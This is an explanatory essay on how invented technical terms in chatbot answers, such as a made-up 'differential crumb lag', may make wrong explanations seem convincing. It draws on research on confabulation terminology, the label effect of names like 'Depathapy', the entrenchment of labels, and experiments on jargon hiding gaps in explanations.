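# Why invented technical terms make AI models' false explanations more convincing

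## What counts as a fabricated technical term

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes base a wrong answer on a technical term that no field uses, and present the term as though specialists had long agreed on it. Psychologists have found, mostly in studies of text written by people, that a name or technical wording can make a poor explanation seem better even when it adds no information. An invented term in a chatbot's answer may have the same effect.

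Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a loaf of bread sank in the middle, and it answers, "Your loaf sank because of differential crumb lag, a well-documented effect in which the centre of a loaf fails to hold its height." Bakers have no such term; it was invented for this example. Without the name and the claim that the effect is well documented, all that remains is that something made the loaf sink, which is circular because it restates what it is supposed to explain. By contrast, the answer that the dough rose for too long, so the gluten could no longer hold the gas, gives the baker something to check (how long the dough stood) and something to change next time.

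The empty answer borrows real words. Bakers call the soft inside of a loaf the "crumb", and engineers use both "differential" and "lag". "Crumb" in the bakers' sense is jargon, a word that a specialist group uses and outsiders may not understand, whether or not the speaker uses it correctly.

### How a model arrives at such a name

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software adds one to the text, usually choosing from among the likelier candidates. The model acquires these probabilities mainly in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labelled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language.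 Spelling follows consistent patterns that the model can learn from these examples, and spelling mistakes disappear as models grow, but the examples are not enough for it to learn a pet's birthday. The research paper of the same name treats this as a sorting task in which a classifier can learn to separate valid spellings from invalid ones but has no pattern for separating right birthdays from wrong ones.

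A technical term resembles both cases. Its form follows a pattern, since scientific terms in English stack modifiers in front of a noun, and models are trained on a great many examples. Whether bakers ever adopted a particular term is a fact about the history of baking, which is much more like the birthday. OpenAI does not discuss terminology there, but the argument still applies, because a model can get the form of a term right without having any information about whether anyone uses it.

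Experiments on word formation support the point about shape. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave an older model, GPT-J, 200 made-up adjectives such as "cormasive" and "friquish", none of which occurred in its training text. They compared the probabilities it gave to the matching nouns in "-ity" and "-ness". For types of adjective that can take either ending in English, analogy with stored words predicted the model's choices better than abstract rules did. For example, GPT-J gave "-ness" the higher probability for "pepulative", in line with similar words like "manipulativeness", which is common in the training data.

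Newer models can build words from parts with some skill. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) gave models the components of recent Korean coinages, and in 82% of cases the models combined them by the same mechanism (compounding, blending, abbreviation and so on) as Korean speakers had. The models were less inclined to coin words unprompted. When groups of four copies of a model discussed a situation that had once given rise to a new word, with no further prompting, a shared new name emerged in only 8–24% of sessions. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, 2025) gave 24 models and 24 students an English test of word-making and metaphor, and the models scored slightly higher on average (0.52 against 0.48). This difference is weak evidence because the students were not native speakers and an automatic scorer built partly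 on GPT-4 marked the answers.

### Confabulation, hallucination and fabrication

People commonly call a model's confident falsehoods "hallucinations". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that in psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing a false memory without intending to deceive, though they concede that the word is less familiar and less evocative. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, also prefer "confabulation", but keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software that transcribes words nobody spoke, where the comparison with hearing voices fits better. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024),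 also uses "confabulation" for confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users.

Confabulation, in the broad sense used here, is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces fluently and presents as fact. The term doesn't assume that the model intends to deceive. The definition includes unsupported statements because a claim can lack evidence without being clearly false, such as the claim that some effect made a loaf sink.

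Some researchers define "confabulation" more narrowly, and they disagree about how. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, given identical instructions. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use nearly the opposite definition. They call a confident error a confabulation if it survives every rewording of the question, and a "semantic illusion" if some rewording corrects it. An invented term could fit either definition. The chatbot might blame crumb lag on one run and some other effect on the next, or it might blame crumb lag however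 the baker phrases the question. A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell which, and that is a good reason to keep the broad sense.

About 40% of the researchers in a survey that Kim, Gal and colleagues cite preferred the term "fabrication." The University of Sussex's *Fakery, Fallacy and Faults, but the AI is no Fraud* (2024) objects that to fabricate something is to make it on purpose. NIST also records a complaint from commenters that both "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. But "fabricated term" need not imply intent. It describes a mismatch between how a text presents a word and how a field uses it, which anyone can check without a theory of what goes on inside the model. Whether the mismatch is also dishonest is a separate question.

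### Three questions, four cases

A coined term is a name the writer has made up. It may be harmless if the writer defines it and marks it as new. A fabricated term is a coined term presented as established usage in a field that does not use it.

Three questions about a technical term in an answer help distinguish these cases from each other and from plain factual error: whether the term is in use, whether it refers to anything real, and whether the claim made with it is true. The answers vary independently. Eighteenth-century chemists regularly used "phlogiston", although no such substance exists. A term that nobody uses can still refer to something real and appear in a true sentence. If "crumb lag" just means sinking in the middle, then "very wet doughs are prone to crumb lag" could well be true.

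| Case | Is the term in use? | Does it refer to anything real? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real term misused | Yes | Usually | No |
| A new term marked as the writer's own | No, and the reader can see that | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A new term presented as established | No, though the wording implies that it is | Perhaps | Perhaps, apart from the implied claim about usage |
| A user's invented term that the model accepts | No; the user made it up | Perhaps, if the user had something real in mind | Perhaps |

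A false claim can also misuse real terms. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, gives the example of a false claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. Biologists use all of these terms, but cellular respiration breaks glucose down. People make the same kind of mistake. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) draws on answers from people who had to respond to questions they could not answer. One answer, about the rules for a type of American retirement account, describes a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts from the age of 65. Neither rule exists, but every term in the answer is used in financial regulation. Looking up the terms would not expose either error, so the reader has to know the subject or check the claim itself.

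A new term isn't fabricated if the writer presents it as their own. Suppose the chatbot had written, "The centre of your loaf probably set later than the edges; call this crumb lag." The diagnosis might be wrong, but readers would know that the term isn't one bakers use and that there is no literature on it to look up. Scientists often introduce terms this way.

**A new term presented as established.** The loaf answer is an example of this case, the only one of the four that is fabrication by the model in the full sense, because the model invents the name and also falsely presents it as established. The loaf answer does so openly, with the words "well-documented", but perhaps more often the model only implies it. Rips, in *"Actorive"??*, a guest post of May 2026 on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a technical discussion in which a model repeatedly used the adjective "actorive",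 in phrases such as "direct actorive eventuality recovery", as if linguists would recognise it. Rips found it neither in the *Oxford English Dictionary* nor through Google. When he asked whether the word was real, the model answered that it was not an established term and suggested "agentive", which linguists do use. So the word had something to refer to, and some of the sentences containing it may have been true, but the model falsely implied that it belonged to the vocabulary of linguistics.

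The model then wrote that it had formed the word by analogy with "causative" and "stative". A commenter warned that a model's account of its own workings is among its least reliable outputs, and Rips agreed. The post is therefore decent evidence of what the model wrote but poor evidence of why, and it is a single anecdote. tropes.fyi's *Invented Concept Labels*, an anonymous and undated catalogue of machine-written style, lists similar compounds ("supervision paradox", "acceleration trap") that AI text treats as rigorously defined terms, but it doesn't report how often they occur.

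Readers cannot rely on how a term sounds to tell whether it is fabricated. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made non-existent terms by recombining parts of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Two fluent English speakers then rated the plausibility of these terms and of rare real ones, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The test had only two raters, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two sets were equally plausible. Still, the result fits an older finding, discussed by Hofmann and colleagues, that people find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts.

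**A model may accept an invented term from a user.** In this case, the baker has picked up the phrase "differential crumb lag" somewhere or made it up, and asks how to prevent it. The chatbot offers advice. The model's error is to treat the term as real, and often to add invented detail. Another model coined "actorive", but according to Rips, Google's AI falsely described it as an archaic or reconstructed variant that sometimes appears in early phonetic research. Jung and Gonen found that models more often acknowledged that a term did not exist when asked whether it existed than when asked what it meant, because asking for a meaning presupposes that there is one. De Boer and colleagues describe the same weakness with false premises in general, such as a request to explain why vaccines cause autism.

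All four cases depend on knowing whether a term is in use, which can be hard to establish. Jung and Gonen counted a term as non-existent if it had no exact match in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They acknowledge that a real term could be missing from the collection, which stops in 2023. A search can also find the same string of letters where it isn't the English term. One of the commenters on Rips's post found "actorive" online in a Latin quotation on Wiktionary, where it was the dative of *actor* with a suffix meaning "or". Whether a term is fabricated therefore always depends on the field and the date, and the judgment should be tentative for a very new or very obscure term.

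### What "persuasive" can mean

To call the crumb-lag answer persuasive could mean any of four things.

If an answer that blames "crumb lag" for a sunken loaf convinces a baker, that could mean four things. The baker may find the answer good. This feeling is called explanatory satisfaction, and researchers usually record it as a rating on a seven-point scale. The baker may understand something new, such as which loaves will sink. This is comprehension, which a circular answer cannot provide, although it may make the baker feel that they have understood. The baker may believe that crumb lag made the loaf sink. Or the baker may act on the answer by changing the recipe or repeating the term to a friend.

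These outcomes don't always occur together. A baker may enjoy an explanation but doubt it, or follow advice without believing it because flour is cheap and trying it does no harm. With a medical or legal question, the harm comes when the user acts on the belief. NIST describes this risk as users believing false content, often because of its confident tone, and then acting on it or passing it on.

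Most experiments on names, jargon and irrelevant mechanisms measure satisfaction by asking participants to rate how good short explanations are. Far fewer test what participants understood, whether they believed the explanation or what they did afterwards, and ratings are only indirect evidence of these outcomes. When Shao (2025) surveyed the field in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, there was even less evidence about false statements by AI systems. Shao suggested that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone might make such statements credible, but called this speculative and in need of empirical testing.

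## How a name alone makes an explanation seem better

Near the end of Molière's comedy *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a panel of doctors asks a prospective doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers that opium contains a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to dull the senses, and a chorus praises him. "Dormitive" means sleep-inducing, so he has apparently said that opium makes people sleep because it makes people sleep.

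The answer may be less empty than it looks. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, point out that the medieval scholars Molière was mocking believed such terms stood for real powers inside a substance. On that reading, the candidate is claiming that something in the opium itself causes sleep, rather than the wine patients drank with it or their expectations. This claim is not very informative, but it could have been false, and chemists confirmed it when they isolated morphine from opium.

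Philosophers disagree about whether a name can add anything to an explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that an explanation is a deductive argument from laws of nature, and on their account naming something adds no step to the argument. Philosophers who think that explanations work by describing causes can accept that a name adds something if the listener learns about a cause from it.

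Familiar category names often make an explanation seem better. If someone asks why a creature flies, "because it is a bird" is a reasonable reply, and a listener who knows about birds can also expect feathers and eggs. The paper *Tautological formal explanations* (2023) notes that people often find such replies more satisfying than outright tautologies. An unfamiliar name is a harder case, because the listener has no knowledge of the category to add to the explanation.

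### A made-up disorder

Giffin and colleagues tested that case with four short stories about odd behaviour, loosely modelled on psychiatric syndromes that few Americans know. In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a co-worker jokes that he should. Half of the participants read that Randy has a tendency to imitate other people and obey their commands. The other half read that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to do the same things. The researchers invented the word and used it in all four stories, including one about a woman who hits her boss, so it gave no information about any particular behaviour. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfying the explanation of why Randy took the painting was.

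The average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it. The sample was 160 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each of whom read one story. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and the name accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.073). The one-point difference is a little over half a standard deviation, which is large for a single meaningless word, though it only raised the average from below the midpoint of the scale to just above it. The label effect is this rise in ratings when the thing an explanation appeals to gets a name and nothing else changes.

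Participants' other answers in the same experiment suggested possible reasons. Those who saw the name agreed more strongly that everyone with the tendency shares a common cause (4.21 against 3.73). They also thought the tendency was more biological and were more confident that other people who had it would behave like Randy. Any of these beliefs might have made the explanation seem better. The researchers therefore ran two more experiments, each with 160 new participants. In each, they added information that might account for the effect, in plain words, to both the version with the name and the version without it, then checked whether the name still helped.

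| Experiment | What the explanation appeals to | Mean rating with "Depathapy" | Mean rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tendency | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| 2 | A condition "defined by" the tendency | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| 3 | A condition that "causes" the tendency | 4.08 | About 4.34 |

In Experiment 2, the name still raised ratings (p < 0.007, η² = 0.047) even though the unnamed explanation called the tendency a "condition", and the gap was not significantly smaller than before. This suggests that the name does more than make the tendency sound like a proper category. Experiment 3 changed "is defined by" to "causes", and the name's effect disappeared, largely because ratings of the unnamed explanation rose. Saying that an unspecified condition causes the behaviour improved the explanation about as much as adding the word "Depathapy".

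Giffin and colleagues print 3.74 for the last figure in the table, the mean for the unnamed version in Experiment 3, but this is probably a misprint. They also report that this version scored 0.41 standard deviations above the unnamed version in Experiment 2 (t(158) = 2.60), which is possible only if the Experiment 3 mean was close to 4.34.

They conclude that readers treat a name as a sign that a cause exists, even if nobody has told them what the cause is. They also pooled the first two experiments and found that belief in a common cause accounted for part of the link between the name and satisfaction (p = 0.005). This analysis is weaker evidence than Experiment 3 because it is correlational. Participants also rated their satisfaction before they answered the question about causes, so liking the explanation may have made them more willing to believe in a cause. They concede that names and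 causal wording might raise ratings independently. But if so, the named version in Experiment 3 should have scored highest, since it had both and the scale left plenty of room for a higher rating.

Names seem to affect children this way too. In a 1999 experiment that Giffin and colleagues cite, Gelman and Heyman told some children that a girl was a "carrot eater" and others that she ate carrots whenever she could. The children who heard the noun were more likely to think she would keep eating carrots, even if her parents did not encourage her.

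It is less clear whether the label effect matters outside the laboratory. Blame can have consequences, and in Experiment 1 participants blamed the person in the story less when the tendency had a name (4.55 against 5.40). In the other two experiments, the name made no significant difference to blame. All the stories were about abnormal human behaviour, and the authors warn that the effect may not extend to things that people find harder to think of as having a hidden essence.

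### The replication, and what readers remember

*The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov, 2022) repeated the first experiment in Russian with 314 people, most of them students on psychology courses. The name again raised satisfaction, from 4.32 to 4.97 (p = 0.001). This gap was about two-thirds the size of the original and varied between the four stories. The name also reduced blame by one point and made participants less inclined to find the person guilty in an imaginary trial, an effect that the American experiments had not shown for guilt.

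The Russian participants were no more likely to believe in a common cause when they saw the name (4.15 against 4.07), which fits the original theory poorly. This doesn't refute the causal account, because Aslanov and colleagues did not repeat Experiment 3, and a single question about a cause shared by "all and only" the people with a tendency is a crude measure of what a reader infers. But the best direct evidence that readers infer a common cause from a name still comes from one study.

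Aslanov and colleagues suggest instead that the name leads readers to file the behaviour under "illness". People know that illnesses have odd names and cause odd behaviour, so they fill in the rest from what they know about illness. To test this, the researchers had 133 students read a story. A week later, the students wrote down what they remembered, then rated the same statements as in the replication. Of those who had seen the name, 72% described the behaviour as an illness, compared with 25% of the others. Only 5 of the 68 students who had seen the name remembered the word "Depathapy". Students in that group tended to use terms such as "mental disorder" or "kleptomania" instead. They also recalled more facts from the story than the others did (37% against 27%).

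So a meaningless word changed what people thought they had read about, and the change lasted after they had forgotten the word. The evidence that the explanation still felt better is much weaker. After a week the ratings were practically the same, at 4.91 with the name and 4.83 without it. Aslanov and colleagues still argue that the label effect persists, because the gap had not shrunk significantly since the first experiment. But they calculated that this comparison had a statistical power of only 0.319, or about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change if there was one. The statements also matched the version each student had read, so students in the label group presumably saw the name again just before they rated the explanation.

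The two accounts are compatible, since illnesses have causes, and Aslanov and colleagues describe their account as a clarification of the other. But the accounts predict different results for other subjects. If names help because readers assume a cause, a name should help with almost any subject. If they help because a strange word next to strange behaviour brings illness to mind, the effect may be weaker for a subject such as bread.

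### Names that other people use

None of the Depathapy stories mentioned whether anyone else used the word. Hemmatian and Sloman (2019), in *Explaining without Information*, studied what happens when participants know whether other people use a label. They use "entrenchment" to mean the degree to which a community accepts and uses a label, and they published four experiments on it in 2018.

*Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (Sloman, Patterson and Barbey, 2021) describes a test item in which participants learned that the label "Carimaeric" refers to stars whose size and brightness vary over time. The question was why a particular star varies in size and brightness, and the answer was that the star is Carimaeric. The answer is circular by design, yet participants who had read that a community used the label thought it answered the question better than those who had not.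 Both groups saw the same name, so the difference must have come from what they believed about its use.

Participants preferred the established label even after the experiments removed several good reasons for doing so. In the second experiment, the community that used the label knew nothing about the thing beyond the label's definition, so the label was only a name for the feature in question. In the third, experts had defined the new label and the listener was also an expert, so participants had little reason to think that amateurs had made it up or that the listener might not understand it. A similar preference still appeared. It also appeared for categories with no coherent causal structure, and a fourth experiment extended it to other subjects. In the third and fourth experiments, most participants could not report that the label's use had influenced their ratings, so a reader's certainty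 that a term's apparent popularity had no effect on them is not reliable evidence that it had none.

Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman, in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, extended the idea to medical diagnosis. In one story, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and they reply that he has "perreptophobia". Some participants read that mental health experts accepted this name. Others read that the two colleagues had found no record of the symptoms and had chosen the name themselves. Everyone read that nothing else was known about perreptophobia. Participants who believed the name was in common use rated the reply as a better answer to the psychiatrist's question.

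A second experiment used "favoniphobia", a fear of winds, and some versions of the story stated that the symptoms occurred together by accident, with no shared cause. Participants still preferred the established name. Common use of the name also made them more inclined to believe that the symptoms shared a cause, even when they had read and acknowledged that there was none. In a third experiment, the researchers asked separately how likely people were to use the label in conversation and how well it explained the symptoms. Common use raised both ratings. The first increase makes sense because a widely used label is more convenient in conversation, but the stories had ruled out every kind of information that could justify the second.

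In the last experiment, mental health professionals generally rated uninformative labels poorly, but they still rated the ones in common use somewhat higher (p = 0.039). This preference disappeared when the order of the questions drew their attention to the comparison, while laypeople's preference remained. The reported figure of 201 professionals may be too high, because Hemmatian and colleagues list four samples that add up to 1,123 people but give a total of 1,054.

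Who uses a label also affects how good an explanation seems. In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman (2025) gave American partisans circular explanations built on political labels. Participants rated an explanation as more informative if some political community used its label than if none did, even when that community was the opposing party. Both Democrats and Republicans were more persuaded by labels their own party used.

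### How the two effects fit together

Giffin and colleagues compared explanations with and without a name, whereas Hemmatian and Sloman compared names already in use with names that somebody had just coined. An invented term could therefore make an explanation seem better by suggesting a cause, and more so if people think the term is already in use.

The first benefit does not seem to depend on the second. Seeing the word "Depathapy" did not significantly increase participants' belief that experts recognised the disorder or that a doctor had diagnosed it. However, the averages for both questions were slightly higher with the name in all three experiments, so a small effect remains possible. In the favoniphobia case, common use of the name did strengthen the belief in a cause. It is plausible that people assume a name exists because someone found something worth naming, and that they become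 more confident of this as more people seem to use it. Giffin and colleagues suggest that scientific jargon, and the irrelevant neuroscience that other researchers have added to explanations, may act as cues to a hidden cause in the same way.

A chatbot could word its empty answer about the sunken loaf in three ways. If it writes "Call this crumb lag", the baker can tell that the term is new, like the name that John's colleagues made up. If it writes "Your loaf sank because of differential crumb lag", it leaves open whether bakers use the term, as with "Depathapy". If it writes "Your loaf sank because of what is known as differential crumb lag", it implies that bakers do use the term, like the name that mental health experts accepted. If the findings carry over, the last wording should make the answer seem best and the first should help it least.

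That step is an inference, because these experiments did not test phrases such as "known as" or "well documented", and none of the text came from a chatbot. Each story's narrator stated outright that a community used the label, and participants had no reason to doubt the narrator. A baker may well doubt a chatbot, or not notice the words "known as". Participants also rated only how satisfying the explanations were, not whether they believed them or would act on them.

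### When it is reasonable to trust an unfamiliar term

Relying on words we only half understand is usually sensible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1973) argued that every language community has a division of linguistic labour, in which many people learn a term but only some of them can recognise what it refers to. In his best-known example, many people who use the words "elm" and "beech" cannot tell the trees apart and, as Sanson puts it in a course guide to Putnam's paper, leave that to the experts.

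Sloman and colleagues extend the argument from the meanings of words to knowledge in general. Someone can truthfully state that zirconium comes after yttrium in the periodic table without remembering what zirconium is, because chemists have fixed what the sentence means. Sloman and colleagues call what the speaker has a "pointer" to knowledge that other people hold. Medical patients depend on such pointers all the time. A woman diagnosed with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo may learn little from the name, but she can reasonably assume that doctors have studied the condition and know how to treat it.

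A general argument also supports this kind of trust. Sperber and colleagues (2010) observe in *Epistemic Vigilance* that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't, so even blind reliance on their competence should benefit us. They then ask whether we would benefit more by adjusting that trust to the source.

Sperber notes in *The Guru Effect* that obscure writing normally counts against an author, but that the followers of an intellectual guru often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He traces this to ordinary habits of trust and interpretation, and argues that these can lead to runaway overappreciation across a whole population. Each admirer gives the next reader another reason to assume that there is something to understand.

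The same defence only partly covers the people who preferred "perreptophobia" when experts accepted the name. Real communities usually know something about the things they name, so common use of a name is normally a good sign that an explanation contains real information. But these participants had read that nothing else was known. In the later experiments, the researchers checked that participants had accepted what the stories told them, and the preference remained. Hemmatian and colleagues attribute it to habit, because social cues accompany real information so often that people keep relying on the cues when the information is missing. The professionals' behaviour fits this explanation, since they dropped the preference once they noticed what they were comparing.

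With a fabricated term, the pointer leads nowhere. Somebody can tell an elm from a beech, but no baker has studied differential crumb lag.

### What a term is worth as evidence

How much confidence a technical term should add depends on how much more often such terms appear in sound explanations than in unsound ones. Suppose a reader meets 100 explanations, 50 of them sound, and cannot tell which from the content alone. In the first scenario, technical terms appear in 80% of the sound explanations and 20% of the unsound ones. In the second, they appear in 80% of both.

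| | Terms mark sound explanations | Terms are everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sound explanations with a term | 40 | 40 |
| Unsound explanations with a term | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that an explanation with a term is sound | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that an explanation without one is sound | 20% | 50% |

In the first world, a technical term should raise the reader's confidence that an explanation is sound from 50% to 80%, and the absence of one should lower it to 20%. In the second, terms are as common in sound explanations as in the first, but they carry no information about whether an explanation is sound, so confidence should stay at 50%.

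Under Bayes' rule, seeing a term multiplies the odds that an explanation is sound by a ratio: the share of sound explanations that contain a term, divided by the share of unsound ones that do. In the first world the ratio is 80/20, or 4, so even odds become four to one. In the second it is 80/80, or 1, so the odds stay the same. A ratio of 1 is no reason to distrust an explanation, either. If 90% of a chatbot's explanations were sound, one with an uninformative term would still have a 90% chance of being sound. A term would be a warning sign only if it were more common in unsound explanations. If terms appeared in 40% of sound explanations and 80% of unsound ones, even odds would drop to a one-in-three chance that an explanation with a term was sound.

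For people, the ratio is probably well above 1 in most technical subjects. A baker who uses the trade's vocabulary correctly has usually spent time with others who know the trade, and someone who bluffs risks being caught by an expert. A language model can learn from its training text what technical terms look like, whether or not it has a good explanation, so its terms may be weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how often models use such terms in good and bad answers, which we can't learn from these made-up percentages.

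A reader who applies habits from the first world to the second will be overconfident. Of the 80 explanations that contain a term, this reader will expect 64 to be sound, but only 40 will be. Checking whether anyone uses the term would expose fabricated terms but not every empty explanation, because a widely used term can still explain very little. Hemmatian and colleagues give an everyday example: "Can't sleep, because I have insomnia."

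## How technical wording hides gaps in an explanation

"Depathapy" is a single made-up word, but technical explanations often contain several terms that an outsider doesn't know. Research on such wording long seemed contradictory. Cognitive psychologists mostly found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication mostly found that it makes texts harder to understand and less persuasive.

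Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine online experiments with 6,698 participants to try to explain the conflict. They noticed that psychologists had usually added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, whereas communication researchers had usually replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were. Any of these differences might have produced the conflict, so Cruz and Lombrozo varied them all.

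### Circular, minimal and complete explanations

In each of the first three experiments, about 730 people read short explanations of three phenomena, such as why some candy gives off light when crushed. One experiment used circular explanations, such as "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another used minimal explanations, which gave part of the mechanism. The third used complete explanations, which described each step: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and the energy ends up as visible light.

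Every participant read one explanation without jargon, one with jargon added to the plain text and one with jargon replacing plain words. For the candy, the circular version with replacement jargon was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released". Electrons are charged leptons, and visible electromagnetic waves are light, so the new wording adds little except that some particles collide.

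| Explanation | Rating | No jargon | Jargon added | Jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | Satisfaction | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| Minimal | Satisfaction | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | Satisfaction | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |
| Circular | Comprehensibility | 4.25 | 4.15 | 3.77 |
| Minimal | Comprehensibility | 4.82 | 4.22 | 3.88 |
| Complete | Comprehensibility | 5.23 | 4.68 | 4.40 |

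In the article's statistical models, adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.68 points on a scale from 1 to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.84). Jargon had no detectable effect on satisfaction with the minimal and complete explanations, and the confidence intervals make a benefit of more than about 0.14 points unlikely for either.

The benefit of jargon is modest. It accounted for only about 2% of the variation in satisfaction with circular explanations, and a circular explanation with jargon still scored below a minimal one without it. But the 0.68-point gain from jargon is over two-fifths of the difference between a circular explanation and a complete one, which is a lot for a few words that most readers don't understand. That comparison is rough because different people rated the two kinds.

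Explanations were rated about 0.3 points less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words than when it was added to them, however complete the explanation was. But replacing plain words with jargon still made circular explanations 0.40 points more satisfying, even though it also made them 0.48 points less comprehensible. These versions were about as long as the plain ones, so length alone can't explain the increase in satisfaction.

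### How a term seems to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers of a circular explanation usually notice that something is missing. If someone says that candy lights up because it is crushed, most people can see that they still don't know how crushing makes light. If a technical term appears where the missing step should be, readers don't understand it, but they assume that it is genuine and relevant, so they take it to stand for that step. They then see fewer gaps and find the explanation more satisfying. A complete explanation has few gaps for a term to fill, so jargon only makes it harder to read.

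This account resembles the idea that a name suggests a cause, since circular explanations often lack a cause. But it also predicts that jargon should help much less when nothing is missing. To test this, the researchers asked 1,014 people to what extent an explanation had gaps, meaning that it lacked information needed for a complete explanation. Jargon again raised satisfaction with circular explanations, this time by 0.80 points, and had no detectable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. It also reduced the gaps people perceived, more so in circular explanations.

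The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of jargon's effect on satisfaction ran through perceived gaps and how much did not. In a later experiment, jargon lowered perceived gaps by 0.44 points, and each additional point of perceived gaps went with a satisfaction rating 0.65 points lower. Multiplying the two gives the part that ran through perceived gaps, about 0.29 points, which was practically the whole effect in that experiment. In the experiment with 1,014 people, 0.48 points of the effect on circular explanations ran through perceived gaps and 0.37 did not, so something else probably contributed there.

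Participants were randomly assigned to see the jargon or not, so the jargon must have caused the difference in perceived gaps. The link between perceived gaps and satisfaction is only a correlation, because the number of gaps participants perceived wasn't randomised. Someone who liked an explanation for another reason might also have reported fewer gaps. Participants also answered the question about gaps just before the one about satisfaction, which could have made their answers more alike. The ratings therefore fit the gap-filling account, but they don't rule out that satisfaction came first.

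Making the writer look like an expert can't fully explain why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying. Jargon also raised ratings of the writer's expertise for complete explanations, but it did not make those more satisfying. Apparent expertise may still contribute, because the ratings rose more for circular explanations, and readers who think the writer is an expert have more reason to assume that an unfamiliar term fills the gap.

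### Invented words have the same effect

Real jargon could have raised ratings because it gave readers information. A reader who vaguely remembers from school that hydrolysis breaks molecules down with water learns something from seeing the word. Studies 2B and 2C therefore used invented terms.

Study 2B, with 509 participants, reused circular explanations from earlier experiments. One was "Food waste in landfills undergoes chemical transformations that produce greenhouse gases". The earlier version with jargon called these transformations "hydrolysis and acidogenesis". Cruz and Lombrozo rearranged the letters to make "dryholysis and egenacidosis" and checked online that the new words had no meaning. Participants still found the explanations more satisfying with the invented words than without them, and perceived fewer gaps. The reduction in perceived gaps accounted for 0.32 points of the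 increase in satisfaction, and the remaining 0.10 was not significantly different from zero.

Some of this wording could still have helped a reader, since "dryholysis" resembles "hydrolysis". For Study 2C, the researchers removed words that might carry real information and invented more natural-sounding ones. "Base excision repair", a process by which cells mend their DNA, became "bensatonicity". They also turned the explanations into social media posts with made-up usernames and random numbers of likes. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* reproduces one of these posts, which says candy gives off light "when candy plotens are crushed". Each of the 1,012 participants rated one post, with or without jargon. Participants again found the posts with invented terms more satisfying and thought they had fewer gaps.

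"Plotens" is an invented term, so these two experiments resemble the case of the chatbot's "crumb lag", except that people wrote the text.

The invented terms seem to have helped less than real ones. Adding the two parts of each mediation analysis gives a total effect of about 0.4 points for the rearranged words and 0.3 for the posts, compared with roughly 0.8 for real jargon in circular explanations. This comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, and the posts also had a different format and less jargon. Real terms may have an advantage because some readers recognise them, or because they carry some information.

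### Asking readers to explain

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Cruz and Lombrozo borrowed two methods of correcting it.

In Study 3A, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, then rated it again. For example, people who had read about scented candles and bladder cancer had to explain how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations, not the circular ones, contained the answer. Among readers of circular explanations, jargon raised satisfaction ratings by about 0.95 points before the question and 0.55 after it. Little more than half of this change came from a drop of about 0.2 points in ratings of the explanations with jargon, and the rest came from slightly higher ratings of the plain ones.

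Writing an explanation worked somewhat better. In Study 3B, 512 people read four circular explanations, two of them with jargon, then explained each phenomenon in their own words. When they rated the original explanations again, the ones with jargon scored 0.42 points lower than before and the plain ones 0.13 points higher. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Neither experiment included a group that simply waited and rated the explanations again, so some of the change might have come from first impressions fading.

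The participants in Study 3B also predicted how good another person would find their explanation. They expected to do better after reading jargon than after reading plain text, but most of that difference disappeared once they had written something. Among the 374 people who made a proper attempt at all the explanations, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any jargon.

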